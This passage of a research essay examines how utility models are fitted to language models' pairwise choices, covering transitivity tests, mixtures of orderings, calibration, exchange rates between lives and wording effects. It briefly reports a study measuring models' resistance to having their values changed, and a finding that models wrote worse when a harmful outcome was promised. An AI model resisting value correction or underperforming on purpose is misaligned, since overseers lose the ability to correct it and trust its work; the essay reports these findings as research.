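Chawla and colleagues looked for such violations in seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They used four tasks with 50 items each: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task several times, with four wordings, both orders and randomly drawn letters as labels.

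Their test measures how far f(x, z) falls short of the larger of the other two frequencies, counting zero if it doesn't, and averages this shortfall over triples of items. To estimate how much shortfall chance alone produces, they first score each item by its average frequency of winning against all the others (its Borda count). They then use isotonic regression to fit the frequencies as a rising function of the difference between two items' Borda counts. From this fit they simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of answers and compute the shortfall in each.

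The observed shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of language model and task. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers repeated the test within each combination of wording and order. The median excess over chance in these tests ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. All these tests were significant at the 5% level, even those with a negligible excess, so the size of the excess is more informative than the p-value.

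The repeated tests rule out mixed wordings as the sole cause, but not position bias. With the order fixed, each pair appears in only one order, so the bias no longer averages out. Suppose the true gaps are 1 between x and y and 0.6 between y and z, with a bias of 0.5 toward the option shown first. If x comes before y, and z comes before both x and y, the frequencies are 0.82 for x over y, 0.52 for y over z and 0.75 for x over z. The last frequency is too low to fit the other two, even though there is only one underlying preference ordering. The main test covers both orders equally and so excludes a constant position bias, but it pools the wordings. Averaging the two orders within each wording would exclude both explanations.

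Labels are another possible cause. The published procedure draws two letters as labels once for each pair. If each letter stays with the same item throughout, a bias toward certain letters would shift all the answers about that pair and could violate the condition.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five logistic models, each with its own utilities and its own proportion of coin flips. They count orderings by an effective number, the exponential of the entropy of the models' shares of the mixture. Two equal shares count as 2, and shares of 90% and 10% count as 1.4. The effective number was close to 1 for nine of the 28 combinations of language model and task and between 1.6 and 4.9 for the other 19. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering for the runaway car, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.9. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five,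 so the highest counts are the least certain.

To check for overfitting, they split the pairs into five groups, held out each group in turn and compared the models' mean squared error on it. The mixture matched or beat both a plain logistic model and a single ordering with coin flips in most combinations. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The mixture found several orderings in nine of the 14 combinations for jokes and city populations, but the extra orderings did little to improve predictions for new pairs.

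The paper also plots predicted probabilities against win rates for Qwen 3.6 35B on the runaway car. The mixture's predictions lie closer to the diagonal than those of the single ordering with coin flips. This is one of the few direct calibration plots for a language model's choices. However, it seems to show the same pairs used for fitting, which favors the mixture because it has about five times as many parameters, so the five-fold comparison is better evidence.

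Language models with more orderings don't always have larger violations, though the explanation suggests they should. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had an excess shortfall of 0.077 but only one ordering, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had an excess of 0.021 and about four orderings. Something other than several orderings must cause violations in at least some language models.

### A single ordering can fail the test

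The argument in the paper's main text covers only utility models whose noise has the same distribution for every option, including the logistic model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances. It doesn't cover the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which each outcome has its own variance. The introduction's claim that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain the violations is therefore broader than this argument.

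Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The Thurstonian formula gives

P(x over y) = Φ(0.5 / 0.141) = 0.9998

P(y over z) = Φ(0.5 / 5.001) = 0.54

P(x over z) = Φ(1 / 5.001) = 0.58

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last probability to be at least 0.9998, so this triple falls short by 0.42, even though each option has one mean and one variance and the means form a single ordering. The option z varies so much from draw to draw that it wins almost half the time against either of the others, while x and y vary so little that x nearly always beats y. A vague outcome could behave like z when the other two options are sums of money.

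In the test by Chawla and colleagues, neither the simulated data nor the baselines can represent options with different variances, because the data come from one curve for all pairs and the baselines are logistic. The mixture may therefore have done better partly by approximating unequal variances. Its advantage is good evidence against a logistic model with one set of utilities, but it isn't yet evidence against the kind of fit that Mazeika and colleagues used.

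Even for logistic models, the simulated data are only approximate. The derivation assumes that the utilities are close together relative to the width of the link function. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, a utility gap of 2 corresponds to a difference in Borda counts of 0.18 for items in the middle of the ranking but only 0.05 for items with utilities of 6 and 8. The curve would then predict different frequencies for pairs with the same true frequency. One check would be to run the test on answers simulated from a fitted logistic model, where it should reject about 5% of the data sets.

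Cycles are stronger evidence. In a Thurstonian model, x beats y more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher, whatever the variances, so three options can never beat each other in a circle. The model therefore satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that f(x, z) is at least one half when f(x, y) and f(y, z) both are. This condition still holds if the normal draws are correlated, if a constant share of choices are coin flips, or if there is a constant position bias and the frequencies are averaged over both orders. The cycle in GPT-OSS 20B would violate it, but a single triple picked from 19,600 proves little, since some close pairs will appear reversed by chance. The number of such cycles would have to exceed what sampling noise produces.

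*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies conditions of this kind to seven moral principles. It tests whether one fixed order of the principles agrees with each choice at least half the time, a requirement it calls the weak utility model. It also tests a stricter version that requires agreement at least 90% of the time. Any Thurstonian fit, with equal or unequal variances, meets the weak version. Close preferences fail the 90% version even if they are perfectly ordered, and so does a language model that chooses at random between the two options in more than 20% of its answers. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) offers a formal test of the weaker condition.

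Passing such a test doesn't establish that there is only one ordering. If two logistic orderings are equally common, x beats y more than half the time exactly when x's utility, summed over the two orderings, is higher than y's. The majority choices therefore follow a single ranking by summed utility and never form a cycle.

### Separating unequal variances from several orderings

An option that ranks high in one ordering and low in another looks much like an option with a large variance. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of orderings to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations. Denver ranks 41st in the most common ordering and third in two others, which together have a 41% share. Denver's population has only one correct rank, so this disagreement reflects factual confusion, not a difference in values.

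The two explanations predict different win rates against cities in the middle of the ranking. Suppose for simplicity that Denver ranks third in 41% of answers and 41st in the rest, while the other cities keep fixed ranks. Denver then beats both the 10th city and the 35th city 41% of the time. If Denver's rank instead followed a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, Denver would beat the 10th city about 21% of the time and the 35th about 70%. Plotting one option's frequencies against the ranks of its opponents can therefore show which explanation fits better.

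For language models that reason before answering, changing the temperature is another way to check whether variation in choices comes from several orderings. In the example with gaps of +3 and −1, the frequency is 0.61. If each ordering keeps its share when the temperature is halved, both gaps double and the frequency falls to 0.56. If the variation instead came from a single draw of the answer token, the log-odds would double and the frequency would rise to 0.71. The check is only suggestive, because temperature may also change how often each ordering appears.

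A fuller comparison scores several fits on the same held-out pairs. The table counts the free parameters for 50 options.

| Fit | Free parameters | Misfit it can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 49 | Scale only |
| Logistic with a position bias and a share of coin flips | 51 | A plateau near one half or a ceiling |
| Thurstonian with a variance for each option | 98 | Options that the language model judges inconsistently |
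| Mixture of five logistic orderings, each with coin flips | 254 | Options whose rank changes between answers |

If the second fit removes most of the avoidable error, the utilities were sound and the link function was wrong. Assuming several orderings is justified only if the mixture predicts held-out pairs better than the Thurstonian fit does. The Thurstonian fit should also include position bias and random choices, so that the mixture doesn't win just because it has a better link function.

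Some error may remain under every fit. A phrase might make the language model more likely to choose an option only when that option appears beside a particular alternative. This effect doesn't show up in any other comparison, so none of these fits can predict it from the remaining pairs, and adding more orderings won't help.

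## What calibration adds to the claim that language models have utilities

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from held-out accuracy that value systems emerge in language models. Some of their further claims depend on the spacing or scale of the utilities, which accuracy doesn't measure, so a calibration check matters more for those claims.

### What published studies report

Most studies that fit utility models to a language model's preferences report accuracy but do not score the predicted probabilities. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the 28 fits have a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944, ranging from 0.889 to 1.000. They cover seven language models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of a given religion, saving people from a given country, saving animals of a given species, and adopting a political policy.

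Easy pairs probably account for some of this accuracy. The first three kinds of outcome state how many would be saved, for example 1 or 1,000 Buddhists, and a language model that prefers larger numbers is easy to predict. Predictions about the policies, which have no such numbers, had the lowest mean accuracy, 0.921. The researchers collected the choices at a temperature of zero, so these data can't show whether a predicted probability of 0.8 is right for any single pair.

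Tim's LessWrong post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* reports much lower accuracy, from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4. Accuracy for GPT-4o was 63.9%, far below the 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues report for it, but the two studies used very different data. Tim's data come from Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave language models 43,960 user requests that each set two of 3,302 values against each other, such as "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Each reply has a grade from 0 to 6 for each of the two values. Tim treated every request as a contest between its two values and added a term to the logistic model to account for requests worded to favor one of them.

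An accuracy of 64% may be close to the best that any fit could achieve on such data. If the favored value won 64% of the time in every contest, a fit that gave it a probability of 0.64 would predict the winner of a single contest correctly only 64% of the time. A fit can therefore be well calibrated and still have low accuracy.

The squared error that Chawla and colleagues computed on held-out pairs comes closest to a calibration measure. They report it as an improvement over an ordinary logistic fit, so it shows which fit predicts better but not how far the predictions are from the choice frequencies. No study seems to have published a calibration slope or a reliability diagram on held-out pairs for a language model's preferences among outcomes, although an appendix could easily contain one.

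Researchers who use comparisons to rank language models do publish calibration checks. *DualEval* (2026) estimates the abilities of language models and the difficulty of questions together. On held-out comparisons, its predictions had an expected calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03, and the reliability diagrams were nearly diagonal. The targets were probabilities computed by applying the logistic curve to the difference between two scores, which makes good calibration easier for a fit that uses the same curve. When the researchers replaced these targets with wins and losses, the error rose to between 0.07 and 0.16, although the fit hadn't changed. Testing a utility model against majority choices instead of choice frequencies could make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated in the same way.

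*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) offers another check that studies of preferences could use. It fits logistic models to comparisons made by language models acting as judges, then computes log-loss on new comparisons. The baseline for this test predicts that each pair will split as it did in the fitting data. If the logistic model does worse than the baseline, a single score per item may be too simple to describe the judge's choices. The baseline needs earlier answers about the same pair, so this check can add to a test on held-out pairs but can't replace it.

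### Which uses of the utilities need calibration

| Use | Error of scale | Error of shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the options | No effect | No effect if the order stays the same |
| Exchange rates | No effect | Can change the rate |
| Testing expected utility | Can't create a violation | Can create or hide a violation |
| Comparing decisiveness | Changes the result | Changes the result |

A ranking needs only the order of the utilities, so accuracy is the right test for it. But even a correct ranking can be misread when choices depend on a context the researcher doesn't observe. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, in this case, a logistic fit to randomly drawn pairs ranks options by their average chance of winning, which can give a different order from ranking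 them by average utility.

Suppose x's utility is 1 higher than y's in 90% of contexts and 20 lower in the other 10%. The language model picks x 66% of the time overall, so the fit ranks x first, even though x's average utility is 1.1 lower than y's. A prediction of 0.66 is calibrated for this mixture of contexts, so a calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem.

**Exchange rates.** Mazeika and colleagues estimate how much of one good a language model treats as worth a given amount of another. For each good X, such as lives saved in a particular country, they fit a curve to the utilities of different quantities N:

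U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Mazeika and colleagues then find the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. They report that, by this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Doubling every utility doubles a and b for all the goods, so the curves still meet at the same quantities. A uniform error of scale therefore doesn't change the exchange rate. For the same reason, the exchange rate doesn't show how strong the preference is. If a is 0.1 for both countries, a rate of ten corresponds to a utility gap of 0.23 between one life in each, and the logistic model predicts that the language model saves the favored person 56% of the time. If a is 2, the gap is 4.6 and the prediction is 99%. Calibrated probabilities are needed to tell whether an exchange rate reflects a slight tendency or a near certainty.

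Errors of shape can change the rate itself. Suppose one unit of good A is always worth ten units of good B, and a tenfold increase in either adds 1 to its utility. For quantities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3 for A and −1, 0, 1 and 2 for B. Suppose the fit compresses the top of the scale, recording 2 as 1.8 and 3 as 2.2. The order is still correct, and one unit of A still has the same fitted utility as ten units of B. But when the researcher fits a straight line to each good's four points, the compression makes the line for A too flat. The lines equate one unit of A with about 15 units of B, and 100 units of A with about 560 units of B instead of 1,000.

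Mazeika and colleagues also compare a language model's utility for a lottery with the lottery's expected utility, which is the average utility of its prizes weighted by their probabilities. The mean absolute difference between the two shrinks as language models become more capable. A uniform error of scale multiplies both quantities by the same factor, so it can't create a difference where there is none. It does change the size of an existing difference, so researchers have to put the utilities of different language models on a common scale before comparing them.

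The link function matters more. Suppose a lottery gives a 75% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Under expected utility, its utility is three quarters of the way from that of nothing to that of $100. Suppose also that the language model follows the logistic model and picks $100 over the lottery 90% of the time and the lottery over nothing 99.86% of the time. The utility gaps are then 2.2 and 6.6, which have the required ratio of one to three. If the researcher uses the normal curve instead, the same frequencies give gaps of about 1.3 and 3.0, and the lottery's utility appears to be only 70% of the way from that of nothing to that of $100.

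Ignoring random answers has a similar effect. If the true gaps are 1 and 3 but a fifth of the answers are coin flips, applying the logistic curve to the observed frequencies gives gaps of 0.78 and 1.83, which again puts the lottery at 70%. Even-chance lotteries are less sensitive to such errors, because the two gaps should be equal and any symmetric curve gives equal gaps for equal frequencies. Part of the improvement in more capable language models could also come from less noisy utility estimates, since random errors in the fit create differences even when the language model satisfies the condition exactly.

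Other analyses in the paper vary in how much they depend on the fit. To measure how much GPT-4o discounts the future, the researchers looked for the delayed sum it chooses as often as $1,000 now. That sum depends mainly on where the choice frequency crosses one half. To measure resistance to value changes, they correlated the utility gap between two outcomes with the utility of a future in which that preference is reversed. Rescaling the utilities would not change this correlation, but changing their relative spacing could, so an error in the shape of the fit could affect the result.

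Comparing how decisive two language models are depends on the scale of their fitted utilities. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* compares decisiveness using Thurstonian fits and estimates the uncertainty by resampling the items 1,000 times and refitting. Resampling accounts for chance differences between items, but an overconfident fit can stay overconfident in every resample. Suppose two language models each pick their favored option 80% of the time. If the first model's fit is calibrated and the second's has a calibration slope of two thirds, the first fit predicts 0.80 and the second predicts 0.89, so the second model wrongly looks more decisive. It is safer to calculate average confidence directly from the choice frequencies, using the same pairs and the same number of answers for both models.

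### From a calibrated fit to a utility

Suppose a researcher finds that a fit is calibrated in the strong sense on held-out pairs. To conclude that the language model has utilities that work as goals, she needs four claims:

1. The fit gives different predictions for different pairs, and these match the choice frequencies.
2. The match arises because the language model's choices reflect how much it values each option.
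3. These values stay the same when the wording or the situation changes.
4. They affect what the language model does, as well as which option it names.

A calibration check directly tests only whether predicted probabilities match sampling frequencies. A match means little if the predictions are all close to one half. But if a fit with 500 utilities correctly predicts thousands of new frequencies between 0.5 and 1, the language model is almost certainly not treating each pair as an unrelated question. High accuracy could still come from a mixture of several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues found for many language models and tasks, but strong calibration would make that less likely.

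However, a single scale may measure something other than value. When Chawla and colleagues had language models compare city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B's answers nearly followed a single ordering. The fitted "utility" of a city in this case estimates its population, and nobody would infer that the language model wants cities to be large. Answers to "which would you prefer?" could similarly follow an estimate of what people approve of, or of what an assistant is supposed to say. Chawla and colleagues say only that language models behave as if their choices came from preference orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

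Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict each outcome's mean utility and variance from a language model's internal activity. In larger language models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the separately fitted utilities. This shows that the information is present when the language model processes a single outcome, before any comparison. But probes might find city populations in the same way, so their success doesn't settle whether the quantity is a value. Mazeika has also said that the fitted utilities explain a language model's preferences well but aren't "the" utilities of the model.

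### When the wording changes

A fit can be perfectly calibrated for one question and still give the wrong exchange rates for a slightly different one. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic reran the exchange-rate experiments with the released code. In the original question, the language model reads two observations about the world, such as 600 Christians saved from terminal illness and 500 Muslims saved from terminal illness, and chooses which implied state of the world it would prefer. To make the consequences of each choice explicit, the critic added the deaths of 500 Muslims to the first option and the deaths of 600 Christians to the second.

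The change greatly weakened GPT-4o's preferences between groups. A number above 1 in the table means that GPT-4o values a life in that group more than a life in the reference group.

| Group | Reference group | Original wording | Cost of each choice stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Japan | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States | Japan | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslims | Atheists | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christians | Atheists | 0.17 | 0.73 |

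In GPT-4o's utilities, one Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives under the original wording and 1.7 under the new one. The order of the groups stayed the same, so the experiment supports a claim about how GPT-4o ranks them but undermines one about how much more it values some than others. More random choices alone can't explain the change, because they would have shrunk all the utilities by the same factor and left the exchange rates unchanged.

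The critic argued that the language model may be judging which news it would rather hear. For example, news that an American recovered from malaria also reveals that an American caught malaria, which is surprising and bad. So someone could prefer to hear of a recovery in Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more than American lives.

The paper's first author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world implied by news, relative to a normal baseline. He wouldn't expect identical utilities when a question states that one group dies, because that describes different states of the world, but he agreed that the paper should have been clearer. He said the malaria problem doesn't arise because terminal illness occurs everywhere, and that adding the phrase "who would otherwise die" had changed the utilities little. He also accepted that language models don't have a single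 utility function, since letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

This reply supports the measurements better than the claim about lives. If the original question is about news, its exchange rates aren't the values of lives in the ordinary sense. If the question already implied that saving one group means losing the other, as the first author later suggested for this experiment, spelling this out shouldn't have changed the rates so much. The rerun was informal and had no error bars, but a change from 6.2 to 1.7 is large, and the first author reported nearly identical exchange rates across repeated runs of the original experiment.

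*LLMs Contain Multitudes* addresses the same concern in deployment. The researchers found that a language model's ranking of countries changes with the context in which it is deployed. They then fitted a separate Thurstonian model in each context to 50 outcomes involving money, animals, human lives and other subjects. A calibration check could use the fit from one context to predict choice frequencies in another. If the predicted and observed frequencies lie on a straight line in log-odds with a slope other than 1, only decisiveness has changed, whereas scattered points mean that the preferences themselves depend on the context.

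### From stated choices to conduct

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities predict free-form answers. For instance, they asked each language model which painting from a particular museum it would save from a fire, and compared the answer with the paintings' fitted utilities. The largest language models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This test goes beyond choosing between "A" and "B", but its questions are still hypothetical.

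*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, from June 2026, tests whether preferred outcomes motivate better work. The researchers gave the seven language models four writing tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The researchers paired prompts that differed only in this outcome. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the language model's own fitted ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

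The researchers ran 8,400 such pairs and also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first version, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
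| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no clear difference for any of the 28 combinations of language model and task, while the plea for effort improved the writing in 25. A larger utility gap didn't reliably help either, since each extra unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. Preferred outcomes also made no clear difference to essays when the language models could reason first. The harmful outcomes are an important control because they did have an effect, which shows that the language models don't just ignore what the sponsor will fund. But the researchers chose outcomes that developers had probably trained language models to avoid, so the effect may reflect that specific training.

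These results are good evidence that the fitted utilities don't act as strong incentives for writing quality. They don't rule out a small effect, and more than half of the comparisons ended in ties. They also don't show that the preferences never affect conduct. A plea for effort is a direct request to write better, while a promised outcome helps only if the language model treats better writing as a means to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that donation advice and refusal patterns followed measured preferences, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Cost also kept the researchers from testing the latest frontier models.

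Better calibration on forced-choice questions wouldn't change any of this, since the check uses the same kind of answer as the fit. Researchers can instead compare the predictions with frequencies in the behavior they care about. Tim did this on a small scale with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model holds long conversations with another and an automated grader scores them. The test covered 20 pairs of values in four language models with highly accurate fits, using four conversations per pair. The value with the higher fitted strength in each pair also tended to score higher in the conversations, though less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini, whose tested pairs had smaller gaps.

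Tim also plotted the predicted probabilities against the outcomes of these conversations, but four conversations per pair are too few to test calibration. For "dramatic craft" over "narrative restraint", the gaps of 1.73 in GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 in Grok-4 correspond to predicted probabilities of 0.85 and 0.999. Even at 0.85, all four conversations would favor "dramatic craft" about half the time.

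In a further experiment, Tim reworded requests that language models might refuse so that they appealed to values each model ranked highly. This mostly left refusals unchanged. The one exception was Grok-4 on a set of requests written by another language model (p = 0.02), which could easily be chance given the number of comparisons. Tim suggests that training has given the language models something like firm rules about refusals, which override the values measured elsewhere. If so, a utility model fitted to ordinary requests would be wrong about these cases, even if it was well calibrated on its test requests.

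### Miscalibration without incoherent preferences

A badly calibrated fit doesn't refute the claim that a language model has utilities, because the error may come from the fit. The critic who reran the exchange-rate experiments noticed that the fitted utility of receiving $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of receiving $800,000, although the language models seemed to choose the larger sum when asked directly. Such an error also distorts the utility of any option that was compared with only one of the two sums. The first author replied that the dollar amounts were often ranked in the right order when the researchers queried every pair, which suggests that the cause was too few comparisons.

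The fits in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* covered far fewer outcomes and almost never contained this error. Within each religion, species or country, the correlation between the number saved and the rank of its utility averaged 0.9998. Pairs with an obvious answer are therefore a quick check on the fit. If the language model answers them correctly but the fitted utilities reverse them, the researcher should collect more comparisons before drawing conclusions about the model's preferences.

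Noisy utility estimates, a change of temperature, position bias, random answers and unequal variances can also make a fit poorly calibrated. The preferences themselves become the most likely cause only if a misfit remains after the researcher has accounted for all of these.

Even then, the language model may have coherent preferences of a different kind. Chawla and colleagues describe language models as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of individually consistent perspectives. Someone who receives one answer sees the result of only one perspective, so an average over many answers may describe that person's experience poorly.
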